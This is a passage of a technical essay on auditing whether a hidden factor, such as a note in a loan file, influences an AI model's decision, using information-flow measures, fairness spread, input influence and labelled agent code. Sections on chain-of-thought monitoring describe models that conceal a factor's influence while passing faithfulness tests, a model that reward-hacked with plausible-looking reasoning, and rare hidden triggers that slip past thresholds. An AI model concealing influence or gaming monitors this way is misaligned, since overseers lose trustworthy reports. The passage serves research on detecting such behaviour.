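Another program scrambles the digits with a large prime number and prints the product of that prime and another one. In principle, a reader could factor the product and recover the digits, but not in a reasonable time. Publishing a loan model's weights, the billions of numbers that control its behavior, would be similar. The weights determine whether the note affects the decision, but an applicant can't tell by reading them.

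Chong's definition has two parts: a quantity f that the reader should learn and a simple recipe g for computing it from the output. A program satisfies *weak required release* if g gives the correct value of f whenever there is enough output to apply it. *Strong required release* also requires that the program can always still produce enough output. A program that prints nothing satisfies the weak version but not the strong one, as would a lender that never sends a letter. Chong wants the recipe to be simple enough for an ordinary reader and compares it to an instruction manual.

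*Bounded release* combines required release, as a lower limit, with delimited release, as an upper limit. For the age rule, the upper limit is that age may matter only through whether the applicant is over 60. The lower limit is that applicants must be able to find this out from what the lender tells them. The upper limit rules out a hidden preference for 35-year-olds, and the lower limit rules out telling applicants only that "we consider all the information in your file".

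The lower limit has to be adapted to fit this case, since Chong's f is computed from the system's inputs, such as the digits of a card. Applicants already know their age, but they need to learn that the system would have treated them differently at another age. This suggests treating the decision rule as the secret and asking whether the letter lets a reader work out the relevant part of it.

### Explanations written with the decision

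In the cases so far, the lender committed to a rule beforehand. An explanation that the model writes with its decision is harder to assess, because the factor can also influence the explanation. On the "who" dimension of declassification, which concerns who authorizes a disclosure, the system under audit is authorizing its own.

One possible test is whether the factor S provides no further information about the decision Y once the explanation E is known, written I(S; Y | E) = 0. Mutual information, I(S; Y), measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another, and the bar means "given". Researchers use this test to study chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call the reasoning *complete* if the prompt provides almost no information about the answer beyond what is in the reasoning.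 *CASE* (2026) presents a training method that moves models towards completeness by making their answers more alike when the instructions differ but the reasoning is the same.

As a test of disclosure, it fails on the running example. Suppose the model writes "debt acceptable" whenever it approves and "debt too high" whenever it denies. For one applicant, the probabilities are:

| File | "Debt acceptable", approve | "Debt too high", deny |
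|---|---|---|
| With the note | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Without the note | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The explanation reveals the decision with certainty, so the note adds no further information about it. I(S; Y | E) is therefore 0, and the model passes. But the note raises the chance of approval by 20 percentage points. If half of the files contain it, the overall chance of approval is 0.6, which leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty about the decision. Once we know whether the note is present, the uncertainty is 0.881 bits with it and 1 bit without it, or 0.941 on average. The difference, I(S; Y), is about 0.030 bits. All of this influence passes through the explanation, but readers cannot see it. The pair of religious-affiliation loan files described earlier had the same pattern.

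A model can also pass by copying the factor's value into its explanation. Suppose the explanation states only whether the applicant is a customer of the sister company. S is then known from E, so it adds no information about Y, and I(S; Y | E) is again zero. Yet stating a factor's value does not disclose that the model used it. If a letter mentions the sister company alongside the applicant's address and employer, the reader cannot tell that one of these facts changed the odds. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a more suitable standard, under which a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the decision.

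The test can also fail a model whose preference the lender has disclosed. Suppose every letter contains only the same honest sentence, "we favor customers of our sister company". Because the sentence is constant, it provides no information about the decision, so I(S; Y | E) equals I(S; Y), or 0.030 bits, and the model fails.

| Explanation | I(S; Y given E) | Does it reveal the influence? |
|---|---|---|
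| "Debt acceptable" or "debt too high" | 0 | no |
| States whether the applicant is a customer, and nothing more | 0 | no |
| "We favor customers of our sister company", in every letter | 0.030 bits | yes |

Jia and colleagues note that completeness can hold trivially when outputs are uninformative, and they add two requirements. The reasoning must be *sufficient*, meaning that it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, and *necessary*, meaning that changing it would change the answer. The "debt acceptable" model can meet both. Its explanation determines the decision, and if the model writes the explanation first and then follows it, replacing "acceptable" with "too high" turns an approval into a denial. A model can therefore meet all three requirements while concealing the influence of the note, because the requirements concern whether information reaches the answer through the written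 reasoning, not whether a reader can recognize it there.

The measurements by Jia and colleagues may still be useful as a rough indicator. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer, and asked other language models to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Measures based on uncertainty and on the answer's sensitivity to each part of the text ranked the two models in the same order as the judges did. A measure of necessity, based on hiding the reasoning from the model, ranked them in the opposite order. This is fairly weak evidence, because there are only two ways to rank two models.

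### What a link between reasoning and output can certify

A related approach measures how strongly a model's reasoning and output are connected. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) consider a monitor that reads the reasoning and predicts some property of the output, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. They prove that reading the reasoning can help only if the reasoning and the output have some mutual information, given the prompt. The gain in accuracy over a monitor that sees only the prompt is at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the property, given the prompt.

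A value of zero therefore shows that the reasoning can't help any monitor of this kind, but a positive value doesn't guarantee that it can. Anwar and colleagues observe that the value would also be positive for an explanation made up after the fact, or for reasoning that merely contains excerpts of the output. In the "debt acceptable" example, the explanation determines the decision, so the mutual information between them is as high as it can be, at 0.94 bits on average for a known prompt. It would be just as high if the note had no effect, provided the approval probabilities left the same uncertainty about the decision.

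The measure is better at detecting reasoning that does not lead to the output. In one experiment, a model trained on math problems could get full marks for any negative number. It learned to write reasoning that looked genuine, including correct intermediate steps, and then give a negative number as the answer. The mutual information between reasoning and answer fell, along with the monitor's accuracy. On a coding task, adding a reward for mutual information during training raised a score for how completely the reasoning covered the route to the answer to 2.6 out of 4, from 1.7 with the other rewards alone.

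A model could game such a reward by copying the answer into its reasoning. When the researchers told a model that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of reasoning texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4 to 55 percent. They found that the copying did not meaningfully increase the measured mutual information, and that explicit attempts to exploit the reward were rare.

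None of this covers the applicant's question of whether the note influenced a decision, because the answer depends on what the model would have done with a different prompt. Anwar and colleagues study properties, such as whether code cheats, that depend on the output and perhaps the prompt. They acknowledge it is unclear whether their analysis extends to properties of the process that produced an output.

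### What a judgment about meaning adds

The three explanations in the table make different claims, but no calculation that treats them as arbitrary strings can detect the difference. If a model replaced "debt acceptable" with "code A" everywhere, every mutual information value above would stay the same. Someone has to read the explanation and decide whether it presents the factor as a reason, in which direction and under what conditions. That reading in effect turns the text into a φ. "We favor customers of our sister company" permits the note to influence the decision. "Debt too high" does not, and neither does a denial that the relationship played any part.

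*Position* (2026) describes a way to test chain-of-thought explanations. Researchers change the input factors identified as decisive in the reasoning and check whether the model behaves as the reasoning implies. For concealed influence, it is more useful to change a factor that was not presented as a reason in the explanation and check whether the decision stays the same.

When the model samples its answers, one contradictory pair of explanations shows that the explanation does not describe a stable rule about debt. As with decisions, one pair is not enough to show that the note had an influence. The evidence of the note's influence is that "debt acceptable" appears more often with the note than without it.

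Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, judge which earlier steps logically support each step of a model's reasoning, based on what the steps mean. They then use mutual information to measure how much each step depends on earlier steps outside that support, and count this dependence as unfaithful. Their formula holds the prompt fixed, so it would not detect the influence of a note in the prompt. But an auditor could adapt it by measuring how much knowing the factor helps predict each statement or decision once the reasons given for it are known.

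This adapted measure gives the right answer in all three cases. "Debt acceptable" refers to the applicant's debt, which is the same in every run, so the 0.030 bits the note contributes are all excess. They are also all excess when the letter mentions the sister company without giving it as a reason. When the letter declares the preference, the note is among the stated reasons, so the excess is zero.

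The measure would also be zero if the lender declared the opposite preference, so the auditor still has to compare the direction of the effect with the claim. The result also depends on how the auditor interprets the text. If a letter contains the phrase "existing relationships considered", one reader may take it to include the sister company and another may not. From the same runs, the first would get 0 bits and the second 0.030 bits.

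## Measuring how much a factor influences a decision

Language models generally fail strict noninterference even for trivial changes to their input, so an auditor also needs to know how large an effect is. Quantitative information flow provides several measures, which can give very different results for the same system. In the running example, the applicant gets a loan with probability 0.7 if the file contains the note and 0.5 if it doesn't. The calculations below assume that half of otherwise identical files contain the note, unless stated otherwise.

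### Measures of leakage

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which seeing the decision reduces an observer's uncertainty about the note. It was 0.030 bits in the earlier examples. Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome.

The measure comes from communications engineering. A channel's capacity is its highest mutual information over all input distributions. Clarkson and Schneider recall Claude Shannon's result that this capacity is the fastest rate at which the channel can carry information with an arbitrarily low probability of error. But *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that the theorem concerns many uses of a channel, while an attacker may see only one output or a few.

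The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith showed that mutual information can be misleading when an attacker has one chance to guess a secret. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) gives an example with a 64-bit secret. One program prints the whole secret in one case out of eight and otherwise prints 1. Another always prints the last 9 bits. Mutual information is about 8.2 bits for the first program and 9 bits for the second, so the second appears to leak more. But an attacker with one guess succeeds more than one time in eight against the first program, compared with a chance of 2⁻⁵⁵ against the second.

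Smith proposed measuring *vulnerability* instead, which is the probability of guessing the secret correctly in one try. Researchers now often call it Bayes vulnerability. Let π(s) be the probability that the factor has the value s, and p(y | s) the probability of decision y given that value. Then:

V before the decision = max over s of π(s)

V after the decision = Σ over y of [max over s of π(s) · p(y | s)]

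In the loan example, the best guess is "note" after an approval and "no note" after a denial. This guess is right with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6, up from 0.5 without seeing the decision. *Min-entropy leakage* is the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, log₂(0.6/0.5) = 0.263 bits.

This is almost nine times the mutual information, but the two figures are not comparable, even though both are in bits. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, describe two channels with three inputs each. Both raise the chance of a correct guess from 1/3 to 2/3, but one has a capacity of 0.33 bits and the other 0.67. The higher-capacity channel always rules out one of the two wrong answers, which is information but doesn't help someone who has only one guess and would not have picked that answer anyway.

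Observers may have goals other than guessing the factor correctly on the first try. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced *g-leakage*, which replaces the probability of a correct guess with an expected gain. A gain function g(w, s) specifies the benefit of taking action w when the factor has the value s. For instance, it can reward a guess that is close, or one that is right within several tries.

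Leakage can then be the ratio or the difference between the gains before and after observing the output. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues compare the two in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, using a database of 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords. A program reveals the password of one user, chosen at random. The chance of guessing the whole database rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, and the chance of guessing some user's password rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. Both chances grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, so the ratio gives 10 bits of leakage for both. The difference is negligible for the whole database and 0.999 for a single password.

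Differences also allow for penalties. Suppose a journalist gains 1 for correctly reporting that a file contains the note and loses 2 if the report is wrong. Even after an approval, the report would be right only 58 percent of the time, so its expected value is 0.583 − 2 × 0.417 = −0.25. The journalist stays silent whatever the decision is, and the g-leakage is zero.

Auditors often don't know how common the note is or what an observer wants. *Bayes capacity* is the largest ratio by which a decision could improve an observer's expected gain, whatever the answers to those questions, provided gains are never negative. To compute it, take the highest probability in each column of the channel and add them up. The loan channel has a Bayes capacity of 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. For one-try guessing, Braun and colleagues prove this from the inequality

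Σ over y of [max over s of π(s) · p(y | s)] ≤ [max over s of π(s)] · Σ over y of [max over s of p(y | s)]

The left side is the vulnerability after the decision. Dividing both sides by the vulnerability before the decision shows that the ratio of after to before is at most the sum of the column maxima, with equality when the priors are equal. The Miracle Theorem extends this limit to other gain functions.

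*Differential privacy*, a standard for collecting or publishing data without exposing individuals, uses a stricter measure. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which no output may be more than e^ε times as likely under one input as under another, so ε limits the natural logarithm of that ratio. In the loan example, approval is 1.4 times as likely with the note, but denial is 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 times as likely without it. The largest log-ratio is therefore log₂(1.67) = 0.737 bits, or 0.511 in natural logarithms.

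Gonze and colleagues object that ε bounds only the worst case, so two systems with the same ε can leak very different amounts. For example, a model that denies with probability 0.003 when the note is present and 0.005 when it is absent has the same worst-case ratio as the running example, but the note changes its approval probability by only 0.002.

The simplest measure is the difference in approval probability, which is 0.2 in the running example. If there are more than two outcomes, for example because "no decision" is also possible, an auditor can use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each outcome's probability.

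| Measure | Loan example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.030 bits | How much does the decision reduce uncertainty about the note, on average? |
| Bayes vulnerability | 0.6, up from 0.5 | How often can an observer correctly guess whether the note is there? |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.263 bits | By what ratio does the decision improve that guess? |
| g-leakage | 0 for the journalist | How useful is the decision to someone with a particular goal? |
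| Bayes capacity | 1.2 | What is the largest such improvement for any prior and any nonnegative gains? |
| Worst log-ratio | 0.737 bits | How much can the note change the relative likelihood of any one outcome? |
| Difference in approval | 0.2 | How much does the note change the applicant's chance of a loan? |

The applicant's complaint is about the last of these. For a factor with two values, Bayes capacity contains the same information, because the column maxima add up to 1 plus the total variation distance.

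### Rare notes and rare triggers

Suppose only 2 percent of files contain the note. An observer who always guesses "no note" is right 98 percent of the time, and neither decision is strong enough evidence to change that guess. Vulnerability is therefore 0.98 both before and after the observer sees the decision, so min-entropy leakage is zero. Mutual information falls to 0.0023 bits. The note still raises the chance of approval from 0.5 to 0.7 for every such applicant who has it. Min-entropy leakage is positive in this example only if the share of files with the note is between about 42 and 62 percent.

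Teuber and Beckert found the same problem when they tried to use vulnerability to measure fairness. In their example, 98 percent of people belong to a majority group. As long as the majority gets each decision at least 2.1 percent of the time, vulnerability stays at 0.98 however the program treats the minority, even if it rejects all of them.

Mutual information has a similar weakness because it can never exceed the entropy of the factor. Suppose a model approves every file of a certain kind unless the file contains a hidden phrase, in which case it always denies. The phrase's effect is five times as large as the note's. But if the phrase appears in 1 file in 1,000, both the factor's entropy and the mutual information are only about 0.011 bits, compared with mutual information of 0.030 bits for the note. An auditor who set a tolerance of 0.02 bits would therefore pass every trigger this rare,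 however large its effect.

Taking the base rate into account makes sense when measuring how much of a secret leaks, because a real attacker would use it. It makes less sense when measuring influence. Teuber and Beckert argue that a biased credit algorithm is unacceptable whether it discriminates against 10 percent of the population or 50 percent.

### Fairness spread

Their solution is to calculate vulnerability as if every value of the factor were equally common. This leads to a measure for two-outcome decisions that they call *fairness spread*. For each setting of the remaining inputs, take the highest approval probability under any value of the factor and subtract the lowest. Then average the results over the remaining inputs:

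spread = Σ over x of Pr(X = x) · [max over s of p(approve | s, x) − min over s of p(approve | s, x)]

Teuber and Beckert prove that

spread = |G| · V − 1

where |G| is the number of values the factor can take and V is the vulnerability after the decision, for an observer who also sees the remaining inputs. The proof is short. With n equally likely values and a fixed x, V is 1/n times the sum of the highest approval probability and the highest denial probability. The highest denial probability is 1 minus the lowest approval probability, so n · V equals 1 plus the gap between the highest and lowest approval probabilities. In the loan example, 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2.

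The spread is 0.2 whether 2 percent or 50 percent of files contain the note, and the hidden phrase has a spread of 1. Opposite effects do not cancel out, so the spread is also 0.2 in the earlier case of a note that helps salaried applicants and hurts business owners equally.

The spread still depends on how often each combination of the remaining inputs occurs. Teuber and Beckert analyze a loan rule with ten groups, such as age ranges, and credit scores from 1 to 10. The rule treats groups differently only at scores of 6 and 7. The spread is 0.2 if all scores are equally common and 0.3 if 30 percent of applicants have one of those two scores. Similarly, a note that reverses the decision for only one applicant in 1,000 has a spread of 0.001. An auditor worried about such cases should also report the largest gap for any single file.

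Teuber and Beckert mention that one can make a random program deterministic by adding its random draws to the remaining inputs, but this can change the spread. Comparing the loan model's probabilities with and without the note gives a spread of 0.2. If the model instead makes separate, independent draws for the two files, the decisions differ half the time, so the spread becomes 0.5.

A corrigendum to the paper withdraws a claim about restricted information flow, the fairness definition that resembles the disclosure reading of declassification, but does not affect the spread. Teuber and Beckert had claimed that a program meeting this definition would approve all groups at the same rate within each declared class. In a counterexample by Marco Favier, everyone from group A in one class has one value of the remaining input, and everyone from group B has the other. The program can accept all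 of group A, reject all of group B and still meet the definition, because the definition compares only people whose remaining inputs are the same. The disclosure reading has the same limit. It can detect undeclared influence on a given file, but it does not guarantee equal approval rates.

### Contamination and the remaining inputs

Clarkson and Schneider measure damage to integrity as *contamination*, the amount of information that trusted outputs carry about untrusted inputs once the trusted inputs are known. If the factor S is the untrusted input and X is the trusted input, the expected contamination of the decision Y is I(S; Y | X). For the single applicant in the running example, X is fixed and the contamination is 0.030 bits.

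The measure has to condition on X because S can influence Y even when I(S; Y) is zero. This happens with the lender that approves when the note and the parity of the application number agree. Someone who knows the application number and the decision can work out whether the note is there, so the contamination is 1 bit. Clarkson and Schneider get the same result for a program that compares an untrusted bit with a trusted one.

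Vulnerability needs the same adjustment. Smith's original measure covered programs with no public inputs, and *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) extended it to programs that have them.

Conditional mutual information averages over the remaining inputs, which can hide a large effect. Blackwell, Becker and Clark (2025) give an example in *NIFuzz* of a function that outputs two bits of a secret if the public input is a multiple of 4, and otherwise outputs nothing about the secret. With uniform inputs, the conditional mutual information is 0.5 bits, because a quarter of public inputs leak 2 bits each. The channel capacity, which they define using the public input that leaks the most, is 2 bits.

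Contamination also depends on which output the auditor measures. Clarkson and Schneider count a program as contaminated if it outputs an untrusted value alongside a trusted one, even if the reader could ignore the untrusted value. A letter that quotes the note would be contaminated in this sense even if the note had no effect on the decision. An auditor interested in the decision should leave the rest of the letter out of Y.

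Conditioning on the remaining inputs X can miss a factor's influence when X determines the factor, as when the note and a statement from the sister company always appear together. I(S; Y | X) is then zero even if the model approves only because of the note, so the auditor has to add or remove the note independently of everything else in the file.

### Replacing an input at random

Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, build this kind of intervention into their measure. They start with a quantity of interest, such as the probability that a particular applicant gets a loan. They then replace one input with a random value, drawn from that input's overall distribution and independent of the other inputs. The input's influence is the resulting drop in the quantity:

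influence of input i = Q(original inputs) − Q(inputs with i redrawn)

An applicant with the note has an approval probability of 0.7, compared with 0.5 without it. If half of all files have the note, redrawing it gives an average of 0.6, so its influence is 0.1. This is half of the full effect because half of the draws put the note back. If only 2 percent of files have the note, its influence on this applicant is 0.196. Datta and colleagues also allow the replacement to be a fixed default. With "no note" as the default, the influence is 0.2 however common the note is, which seems more suitable for a factor that should not have been in the file.

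Their main experiment compares this measure with measures of correlation. They trained four types of classifier on US census data to predict income, and on a survey of young Americans to predict a history of arrest. They trained each classifier once with gender as an input and once without it. The results for logistic regression were typical:

| Data | Gender an input? | Mutual information between gender and prediction | Quantitative input influence |
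|---|---|---|---|
| Census | yes | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| Census | no | 0.043 | 0 |
| Arrests | yes | 0.049 | 0.135 |
| Arrests | no | 0.050 | 0 |

Removing gender hardly changed the mutual information, because other inputs were correlated with gender. The zeros in the last column were guaranteed, since changing an input that a classifier never receives cannot change its output. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against unconditioned mutual information than for the new measure. In a more informative test of the new measure, Datta and colleagues assigned people to ZIP codes at random and, in some ZIP codes, automatically gave every member of a protected group a negative result. The measured influence of gender rose almost linearly with the share of ZIP codes affected.

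A decision with a fairness spread of zero can still be influenced by gender indirectly, through other inputs that gender affects. Teuber and Beckert extend fairness spread to these cases by using a causal model of where the inputs come from. In an invented example, a driver's gender and aggressiveness both affect the power of their car's engine, but only aggressiveness causes accidents. Under the extended measure, an insurer that sets premiums by engine power alone has a spread of 0.36 for gender, even though it never sees the driver's gender. An insurer that uses gender to correct for the difference in engine power has a spread of zero.

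The measure by Datta and colleagues would give the opposite result, because it holds engine power fixed when it redraws gender. It would find no influence for the insurer that ignores gender and some influence for the one that corrects for it. Neither result is wrong. In the loan case, holding everything else fixed tests the influence of the note, while the causal version can test the influence of the relationship with the sister company, including through bank statements. But the causal version's accuracy depends on how well it models that relationship's effect on the rest of the file.

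Inputs can also matter only in combination. Datta and colleagues describe a rule that gives a positive result only to people who are old and have a high income. For a young person with a low income, changing either input alone makes no difference, but changing both does. In their census data, no single input had any influence on the result for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined.

They therefore also measure the influence of sets of inputs and use the *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory, to divide that influence among the individual inputs. For each possible order of the inputs, they redraw the inputs one at a time and record how much each redraw adds to the total influence. An input's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across all orders. Suppose half of the population is old and half has a high income, independently of age. Redrawing both inputs changes the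 young, low-income person's result with probability 0.25. Whichever input is redrawn first adds nothing, and the other adds 0.25, so each has a Shapley value of 0.125.

Datta and colleagues favor this method because it is the only one with three properties: inputs that always have the same effect get the same value, the values add up to the total influence, and an input whose contributions grow never gets a smaller value. They applied it to a man their classifier predicted had an arrest history, although he had no record of drug use or smoking. His race, age and gender were the most influential inputs.

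They acknowledge that any such method reflects a normative choice about which combinations to count. A Shapley value of 0.125 could mean that a concealed factor has a modest effect on its own or a larger effect that requires another input. An auditor should also report the note's effect alone and in the relevant combinations.

### Leakage from a single decision

Mutual information and expected vulnerability are averages over all possible decisions, but an applicant receives only one. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* calls the average perspective static and the single-output perspective dynamic. The simplest measure of dynamic leakage, the observer's uncertainty before the output minus the uncertainty after it, can be negative.

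This happens in the loan example if 2 percent of files have the note. An approval raises the probability of the note to 2.8 percent, which is closer to an even chance, so uncertainty rises from 0.141 to 0.183 bits. The leakage is −0.042 bits, even though the approval is evidence that the note is present. A denial leaks 0.047 bits, and the average over both decisions is the 0.0023 bits of mutual information calculated above.

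*A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* attributes the problem to using one distribution both as the observer's belief and as the standard for judging that belief, and proposes a definition that separates the two. In one example, a secret has three possible values with probabilities 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16, and the output rules out the most likely one. The usual calculation gives a leakage of −0.33 bits. If we instead judge the observer's beliefs before and after the output by what is known after it, the earlier belief has an uncertainty of 4 bits, because it gave each remaining value a probability of only 1/16. The later belief has an uncertainty of 1 bit, so the leakage is 3 bits. The same calculation for the loan approval gives a positive value, 0.002 bits.

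Clarkson and Schneider also define contamination in a single run from the perspective of someone who knows the factor's actual value. It is the base-2 logarithm of the decision's probability given that value divided by its average probability. If half of all files contain the note, contamination is log₂(0.7/0.6) = 0.222 bits for an approved applicant with the note and log₂(0.3/0.4) = −0.415 bits for a denied applicant with the note.

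These values cannot be added across repeated runs when each calculation starts from the same prior. An auditor who ran the same file 100 times and counted 0.030 bits for each run would get a total of 3 bits, but there is only 1 bit to learn about whether the note is present. Clarkson and Schneider avoid this by updating the probabilities after each run and using them as the prior for the next.

The negative value for the denied applicant means that the denial is evidence against the note being in the file, even though it is there. It does not mean that the note hurt the applicant, since the note raised the chance of approval by 20 percentage points. Single-run contamination measures how strongly a decision indicates that the note is present, not how much the note affected that decision.

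## What can be proved about decision programs and the code around a model

A proof of noninterference covers every possible file, not just the ones someone runs, but it needs a description of the decision rule that a person or a tool can reason about. Ordinary code is such a description, but the billions of weights in a language model are much harder to reason about, and Teuber and Beckert leave machine-learning systems to future work. The proofs below therefore concern decision programs without a model, and the software that controls what a model can read.

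### Credit programs and a tax program

Teuber and Beckert analyze three small credit programs. Each receives an applicant's group, such as age in decades, and a credit score. The first program decides by group alone and the second by score alone. The third approves applicants who score at least 6, but requires at least 8 from those in group 6 or above.

KeY can prove noninterference for the second program. The theorem prover uses symbols in place of particular groups and scores, so a single proof covers every applicant.

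A tool called counterSharp measures how far the other two fall short. It counts the combinations of score and decision that can occur for at least one group. If group makes no difference, each of the ten possible scores leads to one decision, which gives 10 combinations. In the third program, scores of 6 and 7 can lead to either decision, so there are 12. In the first program, every score can, so there are 20. When scores are equally common and the program has no randomness, dividing this count by the number of scores and subtracting 1 gives the fairness spread. The spread is therefore 1 for the first program, 0 for the second and, as before, 0.2 for the third. Each analysis took less than three seconds.

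The count also detects unequal treatment that approval rates don't show, as in the earlier example with application numbers. Another of Teuber and Beckert's programs approves only loans of up to 5 units for one gender and only loans above 5 units for the other. If amounts from 1 to 10 are equally common, half the applicants of each gender get a loan. But for every amount, changing the applicant's gender reverses the decision, so the spread is 1.

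A lender might defend the third program's higher threshold on the grounds that someone close to retirement has less time to repay and so must be able to afford larger installments. *Restricted information flow* lets the lender state this exception as a function R, which sorts combinations of group and score into classes. If R puts two groups in the same class at a given score, the program must treat them alike at that score. Here one class contains applicants in group 6 or above with a score of 6 or 7, and the other contains everyone else. KeY can prove that the third program meets this condition.

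An auditor can then debate the exception without reading the program. The condition also catches small deviations. Suppose a programmer applied the higher threshold only from group 8 upwards. With a score of 7, applicants in groups 7 and 8 would belong to the same class but get different decisions, so the program would fail the condition. A looser definition that doesn't compare people covered by the exception with each other would accept the program.

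According to the corrigendum, readers should disregard this part of the paper. But the error concerns approval rates within a class, so an auditor can still rely on KeY's proof that the program makes no distinctions beyond the declared one when the score is fixed.

Teuber and Beckert's largest example is a program that calculates German wage tax, which employers deduct from salaries. The government publishes the rules as 26 pages of flowcharts and as a Java program of about 1,500 lines. The program also calculates church tax, so it takes each employee's religion as an input. Teuber and Beckert wanted to know whether religion could also affect the wage tax, perhaps through a programming error. Such an error was plausible because the program reuses many intermediate variables.

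Testing could not rule out that religion affects the wage tax, because the program has 35 inputs, 21 of which can be any integer. With 32-bit integers, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ combinations. Teuber and Beckert instead used Joana, a tool that traces which parts of a program can affect which others. They showed fully automatically that religion does not affect the wage tax in the versions from 2015 to 2023.

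This kind of analysis can prove that an input has no influence on an output by showing that there is no path from one to the other. Finding a path does not prove influence, because two effects might always cancel, for example. The result also covers only the government's program, and an employer's own payroll software could contain different errors.

### When a proxy reverses the ranking

These proofs hold the other inputs fixed, so they do not cover a factor that acts through a proxy. For such factors, Teuber and Beckert analyze the decision program together with a causal model of the inputs, as in their insurance example.

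In that example, leaving out gender gave a spread of 0.36 and including it gave zero because engine power equals 3 times gender plus 8 times aggressiveness, where gender is 0 or 1 and aggressiveness is between 0 and 1. An insurer that sees only engine power cannot tell whether 3 extra units come from the driver's gender or from aggressiveness that is higher by 3/8. Roughly three drivers in eight would therefore pay a different premium if their gender were different, which is close to the measured 0.36. An insurer that knows the driver's gender can subtract its contribution to engine power.

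The analysis of the credit programs assumes that the score is the sum of an income number and a ZIP code number, which is between −3 and 3 for younger applicants and between −1 and 5 for applicants in age group 6 or above. Under this assumption, the program that uses only the score, and never reads the applicant's age, has a spread of 0.27. The program that sets a higher threshold for older applicants has a spread of 0.23, so it is now the fairer of the two.

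This is because ZIP codes give older applicants 2 extra points on average, and the third program requires 2 more points from them. These effects cancel out, so the program approves 40 percent of both age groups. The spread is still 0.23 because the causal model draws separate ZIP code numbers for the younger and older versions of each person. Someone might have a low number at 30 and a high one at 65, or the reverse. If the model kept each person at the same position within the range for their age, the spread would be zero.

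This is a coupling assumption like the one needed for a model's random draws. The program and the approval rates are the same in both cases, so data on real applicants' decisions cannot show which assumption is right.

The ranking also depends on whether a ZIP code is an acceptable reason for a decision. It might be if the applicant's home serves as collateral. Teuber and Beckert can hold the ZIP code fixed when they change the applicant's age, which reverses the ranking again:

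| Assumption | Spread, score only | Spread, higher threshold for older applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Age and score are independent | 0 | 0.2 |
| Age affects score through ZIP code | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| As above, but ZIP code is an acceptable reason | 0 | 0.19 |

The calculations behind these figures are reliable, but the causal models are invented. Teuber and Beckert worry that a software engineer could use a proof as a "seal" of fairness without understanding its assumptions, and they recommend publishing the assumptions with any such result.

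### Labels for software that calls a model

A lender that uses a language model also needs ordinary software to read the file, write the prompts and act on the answers. The LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for such software. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a noninterference theorem for every program in this language, treating the model as a black box that receives a conversation and returns a random reply.

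Every value in LLMbda has a label. In the simplest version, the label can mark a value as untrusted, secret, both or neither. A value computed from two others gets the labels of both. The conversation with the model also has a label, which combines the labels of all the messages sent, and every reply inherits it. So if the lender marks the note as untrusted and puts it in the prompt, the decision will also be marked as untrusted. The program can check for this label and stop before it issues the loan.

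Information can flow without being copied. Suppose the program never shows the note to the model but adds the sentence "be lenient" to the prompt whenever a file contains a note. The note then still affects the decision. To track this, LLMbda applies the label of a condition to everything that happens because of it. If a step that depends on the note would add a message to an unlabeled conversation, the program stops.

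People often complain that labels in such systems spread to everything. LLMbda has two commands to contain them. *Fork* runs part of a program on a copy of the conversation, then discards the copy, and *clear* empties the current conversation. For example, a lender could fork the conversation, clear the copy, have the model draft a marketing letter there based on the note, and then return to the original conversation to decide on the loan. The untrusted label would apply to the letter but not to the decision.

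Sometimes a program has to act on untrusted data. An explicit command, *endorse*, allows this by removing the untrusted label from a value. It is the integrity counterpart of declassification. In one example, the model reads an untrusted email in a separate conversation and assigns it to one of a few fixed categories. The program then endorses the category so that it can appear in the subject line of a reply. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement cannot expose secrets, because it leaves the secret label in place.

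### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem compares two starting points that look the same to an observer because they differ only in data whose labels the observer is not allowed to see. Let μ₁(y) and μ₂(y) be the probabilities that the program finishes with the visible result y from the first and second starting points. For each starting point, the probabilities over all y may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program never finishes, which includes runs stopped by a label check.

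Standard probabilistic noninterference requires μ₁ and μ₂ to be equal. LLMbda satisfies the weaker condition mentioned earlier, *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference*, under which hidden data may affect only whether the program finishes. For any two starting points that look the same to the observer, there must be a third set of probabilities, ω, such that

μ₁(y) ≤ ω(y) and μ₂(y) ≤ ω(y) for every y, and Σ over y of ω(y) ≤ 1

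In other words, both distributions could become the same one if more of the runs finished. The smallest candidate for ω takes the larger of the two probabilities for each result, so the condition is equivalent to

Σ over y of max(μ₁(y), μ₂(y)) ≤ 1

The running example fails, because 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. This is also its Bayes capacity, since all of its runs finish.

Garby and colleagues tried and rejected as incorrect a seemingly simpler definition, which considers only the runs that finish and requires the same distribution among them. To see the problem, suppose a model that has not seen the note approves or denies with equal probability. The program then runs forever if the decision is a denial and the file contains the note.

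| File | Approve | Deny | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
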